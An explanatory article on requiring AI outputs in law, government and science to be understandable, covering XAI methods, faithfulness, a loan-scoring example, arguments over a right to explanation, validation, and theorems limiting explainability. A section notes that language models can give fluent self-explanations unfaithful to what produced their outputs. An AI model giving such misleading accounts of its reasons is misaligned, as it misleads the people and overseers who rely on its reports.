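# Requiring AI outputs in law, government and science to be understandable to people

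## What an intelligibility requirement asks for

An intelligibility requirement is a rule that lets an institution use the output of an artificial intelligence (AI) system for some purpose only if specified people can understand that output or the reasons for it. Legislators have written rules close to this for lending and some other decisions that seriously affect people, and some philosophers want a similar standard for mathematical proofs. Most of the tools for meeting such rules come from the research field of explainable AI, or XAI. The concern predates that name, since MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, had a substantial explanation component (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025, *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*).

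When a bank refuses a loan application after running it through a scoring model, an applicant in the European Union has a right to a clear explanation. But Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, finds that it is still far from clear what the explanation must contain.

When a welfare office stops a family's childcare benefit because a risk-assessment tool flagged them, the official who signs the letter may know no more than the parents do about why the tool flagged them. Górski writes that in a number of Dutch childcare benefit cases, opaque tools contributed to discriminatory treatment of families, and the authorities relied on the results because the "computer said so".

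The last case involves no victim and, as far as anyone can tell, no error. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. It is a formal proof, written in the language Lean so that a computer program can check every step, and it runs to 17 million lines. The next day the Lean communities certified it as correct in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). People have not yet followed it from end to end. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, posted on 22 November, leaves thirteen hypotheses unproved. Holtz (2026) offered a short derivation in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* on 2 December, but it still lacks one arithmetic bound.

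### Who, what, how well, and how anyone would know

A rule that AI outputs must be "understandable" is very vague until its drafters add details. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) gives a long list of what a requirement should specify, including who must understand what, how broadly and deeply they must understand it, what evidence would show that they do, and who assesses that evidence. Four questions cover most of this list.

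The people who have to understand an AI output could be the person affected, the official who decides, a court that reviews the decision, or a community of experts, and each needs something different. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a materials scientist and a community representative, who can each understand a new technology well enough for their own responsibilities but not well enough to take over the other's. The mathematical community is the natural recipient of the Riemann proof. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede define a proof as something shareable and intelligible to people. This need not mean that any one person understands the whole proof. Zhu and colleagues argue that a group can understand something collectively if its members understand different parts and can find and combine one another's expertise.

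The object of understanding may be a single output, the reasons for it, or the whole system. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) compares describing a system's general rules to explaining how gravity works or how to bake a cake, without reference to any particular falling object or cake. XAI researchers call such a description global, and an account of one decision local. The most important factor can differ between the two. In Górski's example, a model gives income half the weight across all cases, but credit history decides the case at hand. Understanding the system also differs from understanding the world. Martens and colleagues note that "Why did the system deny me credit" and "why am I not credit-worthy" are separate questions, because a model can predict well from proxies that don't cause the outcome. With the Riemann proof, mathematicians understand the output, because experts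 had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis long before, but they don't understand the reasons for it.

One proposed standard for how well a person must understand a model is simulatability, which means that the person can easily predict the model's output from a given input. Weld (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, prefers a less demanding standard, on which a model is intelligible to the degree that a person can predict how a change in an input will change the output. Anyone who can simulate a model can do this, but a person may also know how much a higher income would raise a score without being able to compute the score itself.

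The remaining part of the requirement is checking that people understand the explanation. Zhu and colleagues suggest setting a task, because neither telling an assessor that an explanation was clear nor giving a correct answer demonstrates understanding on its own. For instance, an operator facing an unfamiliar condition might have to use approved records to find the limit that applies and justify calling for help, with the criteria agreed beforehand. Most of the effort in a serious requirement probably goes into checking understanding. If an agency checks only that a letter was sent, it doesn't know whether the recipient understood it. Górski calls the result a "regulatory fiction", compliance in form without substantive effect.

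### A loan formula

A small invented example makes these distinctions easier to handle. A bank scores applicants as follows and approves anyone who reaches 65:

Score = 30 + 20 × monthly income in thousands of euros − 6 × late payments

An applicant earns €2,400 a month and has three late payments on file. The score is 30 + 48 − 18 = 60, and the bank refuses the loan.

| Monthly income | Late payments | Score | Decision |
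|---|---|---|---|
| €2,400 | 3 | 60 | Refused |
| €2,400 | 2 | 66 | Approved |
| €2,650 | 3 | 65 | Approved |
| €2,500 | 3 | 62 | Refused |

This is an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to follow from input to output. It passes Weld's test easily, and an assessor could check an applicant's understanding by asking what another €100 of income would do. (It adds two points, which is too few.)

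The middle rows of the table are counterfactual explanations, which state what change in the inputs would have changed the decision. Either one fewer late payment or €250 more income would have been enough, so the bank has to choose which to put in its letter. The applicant cannot undo a late payment but might find extra work. Researchers use the term "actionable recourse" for explanations that point to a step the person can take. Górski gives the example of cancelling a credit card, as opposed to becoming younger.

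A feature attribution assigns each input a share of the output. Even here, where nothing is hidden, the shares depend on whom the applicant is compared with. Compared with someone who has €3,000 a month and one late payment, and who scores 84, the applicant falls 24 points short, and income and late payments account for 12 each. Compared with someone who has the same income and a clean record, and who scores 78, all 18 points of the gap come from late payments. A bank could therefore truthfully attribute half the gap to low income, or none of it.

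### Explanation and justification

The formula fully explains the refusal, but it doesn't show why a late payment should take six points off the score, or whether a lender may lawfully count late payments at all. An explanation describes what caused a system to produce an output, while a justification shows why the output is right or lawful, whatever caused it. To justify the refusal, the bank would have to show, for example, that people with several late payments default more often, that the law permits lenders to use that fact, and that the record of this applicant's payments is accurate.

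Writers disagree about how explanation relates to justification. Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) distinguishes the two roughly as above, with a justification showing why a decision is good without necessarily describing how anyone reached it. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) treats explanation as one part of justification, and *The human-AI relationship in decision-making* (2021) cites researchers who use the words as synonyms. The distinction is worth keeping because an institution can supply either without the other.

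Górski thinks that people affected by a decision mainly need the justification. He argues that nobody expects a judge to provide a record of neurons firing, and that the parties to a case get facts, legal provisions and a chain of argument. A judge who relies on an expert witness cannot simply report that the expert has decided, and a bank should not be able to do the same with a credit score. The analogy is good, but courts have a known weakness. Górski himself borrows from legal realism, which separates the factors that move a judge, such as bias and intuition, from the reasons the judge later gives. Similarly, a welfare official could cite a valid rule for stopping a parent's benefit even though the case was flagged because of a discriminatory pattern in the data. The parent would need an explanation of how the case was flagged to discover that.

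### When the formula becomes a large model

Now suppose the bank replaces its formula with a neural network that has several million parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training. The same applicant again scores 60, and the bank again refuses.

The bank can no longer tell the applicant how much a late payment lowers the score. The network contains no such number, and the effect of one more late payment may depend on income and everything else in the file. The bank can still rerun the network on an altered application and report that a raise of €250 would have brought approval, but that result covers only the application it tested. Under the formula, it also followed that a raise of €300 would be enough and that any raise below €250 would not. With the network, someone has to test each of these claims separately. The applicant, who could have checked the old score by hand, has to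 take the bank's word for the new one.

The formula does not address whether the account the applicant receives is true of the model. An explanation is faithful if it reports the factors that determined the output, and plausible if readers find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. Martens and colleagues give the example of a refusal that cites "employment stability" when the model does not use it. Most applicants would find that reason believable.

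Readers cannot tell which explanations are faithful by reading them. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Human ratings therefore measure plausibility rather than faithfulness. Better decisions by users do not show that explanations are faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights words in a text to explain a model's answer. It marks random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with the tool than without it, even though the highlights are unrelated to how the model works.

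Plausible but unfaithful explanations also invite overreliance, which means accepting a wrong AI output when one could have rejected it. Jacovi and Goldberg think such an explanation may be the worst case for a judge who consults a prediction of reoffending and believes the attached reasons are the real ones.

They propose asking whether a method is faithful enough for a given task or range of inputs, rather than requiring perfect faithfulness, because an explanation simpler than the model leaves something out and so will be wrong on some inputs. That seems right, but the drafters of a requirement must then decide how much faithfulness is enough. This is hard because researchers cannot observe faithfulness directly. They use proxies that rest on different assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes conclusions that vary across tasks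 and models.

### Four technical routes

The bank could go back to an interpretable model, such as a points table or a generalized additive model. A generalized additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results; a richer version adds terms for pairs of inputs. In Weld's notation, the output is y = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ), and a person can plot and inspect every term. One such model of the risk of dying from pneumonia had 56 components, and its plot for asthma showed that a history of the disease *lowered* the predicted risk, probably because asthma patients received prompt and aggressive treatment. A doctor who sees the plot can set that term to zero. The model becomes hard to understand when it has too many terms or their meaning is unclear, and using it may mean giving up some accuracy, speed or money so that people can understand the output. Jacovi and Goldberg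 add that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs testing like any other.

If the bank keeps the network, it can add a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the complex model has given its output. Feature attributions and counterfactuals for large models are both produced this way. LIME, a widely used method, fits a simple model to the complex one's behaviour near a single case and takes the explanation from the simple model. SHAP, also widely used, assigns each input a share of the output. Much of the appeal of these methods is that they work with almost any model. But the explanation can depend on chance or on someone's choice. Martens and colleagues point out that running approximate SHAP twice with different random seeds can give two different sets of important inputs. They also describe a lender that tells a woman her income was too low but withholds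 the equally true counterfactual that the system would have approved a man.

Unlike a scoring network, a language model can give its own reasons in words, called self-explanations. The bank might have such a model read the file, recommend a decision and draft the letter, and the letter would probably be the clearest document in this example. But the stated reasons are also generated text, and their fluency is not evidence that they reflect whatever produced the recommendation. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that this problem comes from training, which pushes language models towards explanations that sound right over ones that are faithful.

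Researchers can also study the intermediate values, called activations, that a network computes as it processes an input. In activation patching, they copy some activations from one run into another and see how the output changes. With the loan network, they might take the run for the applicant with three late payments, insert activations from the run for an otherwise identical applicant with two, and find where in the network the score begins to change. Because this method intervenes in the network's computation, it can serve as a check on the other kinds of explanation. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) used it to test self-explanations and found, on two sets of questions, that the more plausible ones also tended to be more faithful, though the sample was small and another language model rated plausibility. The immediate audience for such work is researchers and technically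 trained auditors, so a refused applicant would still need someone to explain the findings in terms of late payments.

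## The arguments for and against requiring understanding

### Contesting decisions and planning around them

A loan applicant's wish to know why they were refused doesn't by itself give the bank a duty to explain. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh makes probably the most developed argument for such a duty in *The Right to Explanation* (2021). One of her examples is IMPACT, a model that Washington, D.C., introduced in 2009 to rate schoolteachers and help decide whom to fire. It was complex and proprietary, and the teachers could find nobody to explain it to them.

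Vredenburgh treats a right as a limit on decision-makers that has to protect a weighty interest, protect it better than the alternatives would, and come at a tolerable cost. Her argument is roughly this:

1. People have a weighty interest in "informed self-advocacy": having a say in the rules, planning their conduct around them, and getting mistakes or unfair treatment corrected.
2. Opaque decisions threaten this interest in institutions that hold power over people who cannot realistically opt out.
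3. Explanations protect the interest better than other kinds of information do.
4. Institutions can provide explanations at a tolerable cost.

Conclusion: people subject to such institutions have a right to explanation.

Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas argued in 2018 that an explanation can show people how to get a different result next time, and that it gives them something to dispute.

The third premise is open to doubt, because people sometimes contest a decision without being given an explanation. In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skill service jobs and got none. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade, on a personality test. No employer explained its decision, but Behm's father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint based on that score alone. Vredenburgh replies that most applicants don't have a father who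 is a lawyer. Someone who learns that an employer rejected them over their credit score is unlikely to know that the employer took the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it is probably a poor sign. To object, they need to know why the employer uses credit scores.

Cost is the harder problem. An explanation detailed enough to be true of a complex system may be useless to anyone who cannot afford an expert, while a simple one may leave out what matters. Writing a personal explanation for every applicant would also be expensive for the bank. Vredenburgh would therefore require institutions to give people only a high-level description of the rules and the main reasons for them, plus general facts about what tends to produce the results that the rules reward. Free experts could help to provide this information. The bank with the neural network could tell the applicant that it lends to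 people who are likely to repay, that it counts late payments because they predict default, and that people with some savings miss fewer payments. It would not have to trace how the network arrived at a score of 60. So part of what Vredenburgh calls explanation is justification, and part of it concerns how people come to repay loans rather than how the model works.

She thinks that knowing the rule is often enough to catch a mistake. An Australian government system looked for welfare overpayments by spreading each person's yearly income evenly across fortnights. If someone earned 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, the system would assume they earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight, including those when they had no income and rightly claimed benefits. Anyone with seasonal work who hears the rule can see the error without a record of how the system handled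 their own file.

That rule fits in a sentence, but a neural network's may not. Vredenburgh relies on researchers being able to build a simpler version of a complex model and read the rules off it. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, doubt that this works for methods such as LIME, which fit a straight line to a curve. The line is accurate only near the point where it touches the curve, so the weights that the bank reports to one applicant may not hold for the next. If they are right, the fourth premise is weakest for complex models such as neural networks, which started the debate.

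Cordasco and Véliz, writing in the *Journal of Business Ethics* in 2026, argue that people's interest in self-advocacy is not enough by itself to establish a general right to explanations. An explanation helps people stand up for themselves only if it is true and someone can check it independently. That requirement may be easy to meet when a decision-maker can set the criteria in advance, as a lender largely can. In more open-ended decisions, such as which young scientist to fund, people have to discover what matters as they go, and Cordasco and Véliz argue that requiring true and checkable explanations makes these decisions worse. They accept that legality, fairness and trust can justify explanations in some cases. *No right to an explanation* goes further and denies that there is such a right in most cases, even for a specific bureaucratic decision. Vredenburgh's argument seems strongest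 for welfare, credit and punishment, where people cannot opt out and officials are supposed to follow rules anyway.

### Exposing unlawful grounds

The law often specifies what a decision-maker must consider, such as a child's interests in a custody case, or must ignore, such as race in a criminal prosecution. People who break these rules rarely say so, so courts can enforce the rules only if someone can find out which factors affected the decision. This applies to AI systems as much as to officials. Finale Doshi-Velez, Mason Kortz and colleagues make this argument in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*.

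They think that institutions can usually provide the necessary explanation. To learn whether race affected a loan decision, an auditor can change the applicant's race, run the system again and see whether the decision changes. The auditor doesn't need to look inside the model, so the lender can keep its trade secrets. This test is harder when the model uses proxies. If it infers gender from shopping patterns, for example, changing only the gender on the form may not affect anything the model relies on. The same problem arises with age. To detect a proxy, the institution has to collect information that it isn't allowed to use in its decisions.

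This argument requires an explanation that is faithful to how the model made its decision. Vredenburgh's applicant needs only a true general account of the rules, but a court looking for discrimination would learn nothing from a list of legitimate factors that the model never used.

Statistics are an alternative to explanations, and they are the only way to detect some discrimination. But a finding that a bank approves too few women does not establish whether it wronged a particular woman. In US jury selection, employment and housing law, statistics showing that a process disproportionately excludes one race or gender can be enough to require the decision-maker to give an explanation.

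Doshi-Velez and colleagues argue that a decision-maker owes an explanation only when the decision affects someone else, knowing about an error would be useful, and there is some reason to suspect one. They worry that a company might never sell a smart toaster if the toaster had to explain its toasting decisions. The third condition is hard to meet when a system is opaque. An applicant who doesn't know which factors a model uses has little basis for suspecting an error, so an auditor or the institution itself has to look for errors.

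### Finding one's way without a machine

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, worry about whole societies rather than individual applicants. They argue that states and economies serve people fairly well partly because they need people to pay taxes, staff offices and apply the law. As AI takes over this work, that pressure weakens. One of their proposed remedies, which takes up a single sentence of a long paper, is to require AI systems or their outputs to be highly understandable, so that people can still find their own way through law, institutional processes and science. The argument behind it can be put like this:

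1. States will be under strong pressure to let AI draft, interpret and apply rules, because it is cheaper and faster and their rivals will do it.
2. Rules that mainly machines write and read may come to suit machines better than people.
3. People who can use the rules only through AI are no longer independent participants in the legal system.
4. A standard of human understandability would keep the rules usable.

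Conclusion: institutions should adopt such a standard.

The second premise contains the mechanism they fear. At present, legislators cannot make rules much more complicated than officials can apply and judges can interpret. This limit holds even if nobody cares whether the public understands the rules. If one AI system drafted the rules for housing benefit and another processed the claims, the first could replace a dozen conditions with ten thousand, each making payments slightly more accurate, and revise them every month. The second could still apply them. A claimant would have to ask an AI assistant whether a claim was worth making and, if it failed, why. A politician who wanted to help would be in much the same position. Kulveit and colleagues expect that politicians may turn to AI for advice on what to legislate, how to word it and even what the law already is, and that any human review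 of AI decisions may depend on more AI. All this could happen without an AI seizing power, and each step might look like an improvement.

An obvious objection is that few people today can deal with tax law without an accountant or a lawyer. One reply is that lawyers have read the law, and a client who distrusts one lawyer can ask another, whereas in the housing example no human profession could check what the assistants said. This reply suggests a weaker requirement than the original, that enough human experts understand each rule even if most citizens do not. Kulveit and colleagues leave open how high the standard should be and who would judge it.

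People can also understand a rule perfectly and have no power over it, as many subjects of dictatorships do. According to the paper, people have influence largely because states depend on them. Readable statutes would not restore that dependence. Understandability seems more like a precondition for influence than a source of it. The same list of remedies includes AI delegates to represent people's interests, which works in the opposite direction because people would then deal with institutions through machines. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that the more value a limit on AI sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it.

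Their first two premises are forecasts. Readers who doubt them may prefer Seth Lazar's argument, which doesn't depend on any. MINT Lab's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation* summarizes his view that power over people must meet a publicity requirement, meaning that the public must be able to know about it and challenge it. Opaque systems that governments already use could make this impossible.

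### The double standard

One argument against requiring understanding is that judges, doctors and loan officers are opaque too. In 2019 the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argued that regulators risk holding algorithms to too high a standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. They reasoned that people often cannot give a true account of what caused their decisions, and that we accept the decisions anyway if the stated reasons are good enough. Demanding an account of a machine's inner workings would therefore be a double standard.

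Both premises have good support. Doshi-Velez and colleagues cite psychological research from the 1970s showing that people are notoriously inaccurate about why they acted as they did. Babic and colleagues explain that an American appeals judge asks whether the trial judge made legal errors and gave sound reasons. If the trial judge is a former prosecutor, the appeals judge may privately suspect a bias towards the police, but this suspicion has no bearing on the review. Babic and colleagues concede in a footnote that evidence of a bribe would matter.

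However, the objection only supports asking no more of AI than of people. Doshi-Velez and colleagues accept this and recommend that, for now, an AI system should be able to explain itself wherever the law would require a person to. A weaker requirement would let officials and companies use software to avoid explaining their decisions, while a stronger one might hold back useful systems. Vredenburgh avoids the objection differently, because her right to explanation also applies to human bureaucracies. She illustrates life without this right using Kafka's *The Trial*, which contains no computers.

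People and AI systems also differ in ways that could justify different standards. A doctor can usually give reasons for a diagnosis months later, while an AI system can do so only if its designers arranged for it to store the necessary information. This is a reason to require less explanation from AI, or at least to set the requirement before the system is built. But an auditor can run the same model a thousand times with small changes, which nobody can do with a judge. The law doesn't require juries to explain their verdicts, partly because they might then choose popular verdicts over correct ones. Doshi-Velez and colleagues see no need to shield AI systems in this way. Scale may also matter, because a prejudiced loan officer harms the customers of one branch, while a bank may use the same model for every applicant in the country.

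Holding AI to the same standard of explanation as people, as Doshi-Velez and colleagues recommended in 2017, seems a sensible default. But the standard has since become easier to meet in form, because language models can now produce articulate reasons for almost anything. If it requires only that the stated reasons sound good, it will exclude very little.

### Testing instead of explaining

People have taken paracetamol for decades, and researchers still do not fully understand how it relieves pain. Babic and colleagues, citing work by Alex London, attribute the public's trust in such drugs to clinical trials and to the institutions that run and oversee them. London argued in 2019 that medical AI should likewise have to be accurate before it has to be explainable. David Weinberger, one of Doshi-Velez's co-authors, has argued along similar lines for judging AI by whether it achieves publicly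 agreed goals. The general argument has these premises:

1. People affected by an AI output mainly need it to be accurate, safe and fair.
2. Tests can show whether it is, without any account of how the system works.
3. Explanations cost money and can mislead.

Conclusion: regulators should rely on validation, meaning systematic testing of outputs, more than on explanation.

*Explainable AI does not provide the explanations end-users are asking for* (2023) compares AI with drugs, which go through staged randomized trials and are monitored after release. It concludes that patients and other end-users gain far more from rigorous validation than from explanations. Some transparency is still necessary, because outsiders must be able to run the tests independently of the developer.

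Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, makes the second premise more precise. Trusting a model means trusting it to do something in particular, so Shen starts from a contract that specifies the data the model will face, the tasks it has to perform and what counts as success. How far the model deserves trust is then a probability:

P(the model fulfils the contract | B)

Here B stands for all the available evidence about the model's behaviour, such as test results and mathematical proofs. The bank's contract might require the model to misjudge no more than 5% of applicants next year and to treat men and women with the same record alike. Anyone who can run the model at will can collect this evidence without understanding the model. Shen therefore holds that being able to run the model at will is necessary and sufficient for trust, and that interpretability is neither.

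In *Beyond Explainability*, Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025) propose testing AI systems before and after deployment, independent audits and liability for failures. They classify systems by validity (reliability, consistency and robustness) and explainability. They would accept a valid but opaque diagnostic tool in medicine, but would keep an explainable system without full validation out of high-stakes uses and let its developers improve it under supervision. They warn that validation must not become an excuse for opacity, and would still require developers to invest in explanations where the cost is reasonable and the benefit significant. In science, *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026) similarly recommends that researchers who use AI to measure something, such as economic policy uncertainty, state their criteria and check the outputs against them, using evidence from human labels, instruments,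 administrative data or theory.

The comparison with drugs is weaker for loans and benefits than for medicine. Patients can often tell whether a painkiller has worked, and can stop taking it if it has not, but a refused applicant cannot tell whether the refusal was a mistake. The bank cannot easily tell either, because it never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid. Its tests therefore mostly cover the people it approved.

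Good test results also don't show individuals whether the decisions about them were correct. Suppose a bank refuses 10,000 people a year and somehow knows that 3% of its refusals are mistakes. It has wronged 300 people, and nobody knows which ones. Doshi-Velez and colleagues make the general point that evidence about overall performance cannot establish who was to blame in a particular case.

Finally, testers need a contract that somebody can write down. Shen admits that interpretability helps when a contract is vague, and that ethical principles are hard to express in computable terms, although he thinks we should try. Doshi-Velez and colleagues recommend explanation when the goals are unclear or the inputs may be wrong, so the two sides roughly agree on when testing isn't enough. Testing isn't enough for much of the law, because the law relies on terms like "reasonable" and "the best interests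 of the child". The contract for a formal proof, by contrast, is completely precise. The Lean communities certified the Riemann proof as correct in November 2026, which settles that the hypothesis is true. Whether that is enough depends on whether mathematicians want truth or understanding.

*Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) proposes a compromise in which institutions avoid uses of AI that largely replace human decision-making and leave people to check the outputs. Under this compromise, they could still use opaque systems in other roles, even for high-risk decisions, as long as people can explain the decisions. A benefits office might let a model pick out files for an official to examine from scratch. The Dutch childcare cases suggest some caution even here, because being picked out can itself harm people.

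### Justification as the target

Górski and Babic and colleagues reject explanation for a different reason, which is that causes are not what the law cares about. Their shared argument is as follows:

1. Whether a decision is lawful or fair depends on the reasons that support it.
2. An account of what happened inside a model does not supply those reasons.
3. For complex models, the usual methods do not even provide a true account of what happened inside.

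Conclusion: institutions should owe people a justification instead.

Górski borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between how people arrive at an idea (the context of discovery) and how they defend it (the context of justification). A chemist may think of a molecular structure in a dream, but has to defend it with experiments. In Górski's view, technical explanations belong to the context of discovery and mostly help developers, while someone whose application is refused needs the kind of reasoned argument that parties to a court case get.

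Babic and colleagues imagine a simple, fully transparent algorithm for allocating donor organs. It weighs all the proper factors, but it also cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. Nobody should accept this algorithm, even though everyone could understand it. To justify a patient's low place in the queue, Babic and colleagues would compare the patient's need, the likelihood that the transplant succeeds and the years of good health it would bring with the same figures for other patients. They would also look at the overall pattern. If the 50 Black patients in a queue are younger and healthier than the 50 white patients and the algorithm still puts every white patient first, it is hard to see what could justify the result.

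The first two premises are sound, but they do not make causal explanation unnecessary. Babic and colleagues suggest that we may want to insist that race never enters the calculation, whatever the consequences. That is a demand about what the algorithm does, so to check it, somebody has to find out what information the algorithm used. The pattern in the queue would reveal a gross violation but could easily miss a small one. Babic and colleagues' exception for bribes has the same basis.

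Justifications are also becoming very easy to write. Górski acknowledges that a language model could produce a seemingly convincing one from the details of a credit case. He hopes to make such texts more dependable by adding logical rules that express expert knowledge of how the scoring system works. Babic and colleagues are sceptical of automating justification at all, because they see moral reasoning as a human task. Even if it made no factual errors, a good language model given the file of the applicant who scored 60 could probably write a respectable letter refusing the loan and an equally respectable one granting it. A justification restrains the bank only if somebody independent can reject it and the bank has to apply the same reasons to the next applicant with a similar file.

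These critics of explanation and Vredenburgh all want the applicant's letter to state the reasons that support the decision rather than describe the network. Their main disagreement is over whether anyone can state simple rules that are true of a complex model.

### Who would have to understand what

Each argument supports a different requirement:

| Argument | Who has to understand | What they have to understand |
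|---|---|---|
| Self-advocacy | The person affected, if necessary with an expert's help | The rule, the reasons for it and what tends to lead to a better result |
| Unlawful grounds | An auditor or a court | Which factors changed this particular decision |
| Finding one's way unaided | Citizens, or at least a human profession | The rules and procedures themselves |
| Double standard | Whoever can now demand reasons from a human decision-maker | Whatever a human decision-maker would have to tell them |
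| Validation | Testers and regulators | What the system has to achieve and how it performed |
| Justification | The person affected and anyone who reviews the decision | The facts, the law and the argument that connects them |

A bank could meet one of these requirements without meeting another. Its letters might give applicants everything Vredenburgh asks for and still be useless to an auditor who suspects discrimination, because only the auditor needs a faithful account of the individual decision. The auditor's findings might show whether the bank had discriminated without helping anyone plan their next application.

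The proposal by Kulveit and colleagues is unusual in two ways. It need not involve looking inside a model, since a statute can be short and clear even if nobody understands the system that drafted it. It is also the only one of these requirements that could go unmet because people rely on a machine's help. A free chatbot that explained tax law accurately would serve Vredenburgh's purposes well, but a citizen who could not understand the law without it would be in the position that Kulveit and colleagues want to prevent.

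## What is lost when outputs must be simple enough to explain

Vredenburgh's argument for a right to explanation works only if institutions can explain their decisions without giving up too much, and one argument for relying on tests is that explanations require them to give up too much. The legibility cost of an output is the accuracy, speed or money that an institution gives up so that people can understand it. For some tasks, a mathematical proof shows that there is always some loss. For others, researchers have measured the loss, mostly in accuracy, and it is often small.

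### Four conditions that cannot all hold

In May 2026, Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, proved that an AI system and its explanation cannot satisfy all four of the following conditions:

1. The system works in a complex environment, where the right output depends on the input in a complicated way.
2. The system performs well.
3. People can understand the explanation.
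4. The explanation is completely faithful to the system's behaviour.

The proof requires a way to measure each condition. Suzuki and Wang measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that turns the input into the right output (Kolmogorov complexity), and performance by the probability that the system gives to the right output. An explanation is completely faithful if someone following fixed rules could use it to calculate the probability of every possible output to any precision. Understanding is the hardest condition to define, so they consider only length, because nobody can understand an explanation that is too long to read, although a short one may still be baffling.

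The reasoning resembles data compression. Suppose someone has a completely faithful explanation of how a system responds to a request. They can calculate how probable each response is and list the responses from most to least probable. They then need only the right response's position in the list to identify it, and if the system is good, that position is a small number. The explanation and the position together work as a program for producing the right response, so they cannot be shorter than the shortest such program. If the task is complex, that program is long, and since the position adds little length, the explanation has to be long.

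In symbols, leaving out some technical conditions:

−log₂ Q(y|x) + L|e| + 2 log₂(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

Here Q(y|x) is the probability that the system assigns to output y for input x, so the first term is small when the system performs well. The explanation e has |e| characters, each taking up to L bits (7 for basic English text). C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y from x, and c is a constant that does not depend on the system.

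Suppose the right answer to a request is a long report, the shortest program that produces it takes 70,000 bits, and c is small enough to ignore. If a system gives this report a probability of about one in a thousand, the first term is about 10, and a completely faithful explanation needs nearly 10,000 characters. An explanation of 1,400 characters would be possible only if the system were useless, giving the right report a probability of about one in 2 to the power of 60,000.

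A simpler version of the limit comes from counting. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) shows that at most 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1 different systems can have descriptions of k bits or fewer. For a loan form with three yes/no questions, there are 8 possible applicants and 2⁸ = 256 possible rules for deciding which of them get a loan. There are only 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 descriptions of up to 4 bits, so at least 225 of the rules have no exact description that short. With 20 questions, there are about a million possible applicants, and the number of possible rules is 2 to the power of 1,048,576. A page of 3,000 characters holds 21,000 bits, so only a tiny fraction of those rules can be described exactly in one page.

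But a bank doesn't choose its rule at random, and its old points formula, one of the rare rules that fit on a single line, might predict repayment very well. So counting the possible rules isn't enough to show that the best one is long. Suzuki and Wang's theorem does show this, but only where the environment is complex.

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019) used a similar counting argument and considered avoiding the problem by limiting a system to decisions it can explain. Such a system would sometimes have to pass over the best decision because it couldn't explain it.

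### What the theorem leaves open

Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so nobody can check directly whether a real environment is complex enough for the theorem to matter. Suzuki and Wang hypothesize that no short program will write text as well as large models do, and point out that computers wrote poorly until models became large. That seems a safe assumption for language, but a less safe one for predicting who will repay a loan.

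Complete faithfulness is also a much stricter standard than most people need. An auditor looking for race discrimination needs to know whether race changed a decision, not the probability of every possible output. A model's own code and parameters are completely faithful, but they take too long to read. Suzuki and Wang calculate that a person reading day and night at 238 words a minute would get through about 4 billion bits a year, so reading a small language model with a billion 16-bit parameters would take four years.

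The theorem sets no limit on explanations that are only partly faithful, and Suzuki and Wang recommend that researchers and regulators aim for these, concentrating on the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use. Rao shows that, for smooth functions, the length of an accurate explanation of the whole function can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, but an accurate explanation of one region can be much shorter. The bank might therefore be able to tell an applicant truthfully how its network treats similar files, even if no readable document describes how it treats everyone. Rao concludes that regulators cannot have unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can understand and negligible error all at once, and suggests that some current proposals implicitly require all three.

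The theorem also applies to an explanation of how a system responds to one input, but it never forces that explanation to be much longer than the output itself. A program can produce a report simply by containing it, so C(y|x) is at most slightly more than the report's length. The theorem therefore requires very little length in an explanation of a loan decision, which may be one word, and never much more than two pages for a two-page letter. The limit becomes serious when the output is itself too long to read. It could also become serious for an account of every decision a bank makes in a year, since these can be treated as one very long output.

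The theorem doesn't limit justifications either. Yampolskiy imagines a chess program that justifies sacrificing its queen by showing that the sacrifice forces checkmate in 12 moves. This proves that the move is right without describing how the program found it. Yampolskiy expects some such proofs to be too long or difficult for anyone to follow, but that depends on the problem, not on the size of the model.

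### Credit files and other tables of data

Banks and benefits offices mostly work with tabular data, where each row is a person and each column is a fact about them. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has long argued that complex models are seldom necessary for such data. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She finds that simple and complex models often perform about equally well when the columns are meaningful.

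Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, a model with three rules had similar error rates. The simpler model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. The result is striking, but COMPAS was a weak model to compare against. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin thinks its formula might be interpretable if the company published it.

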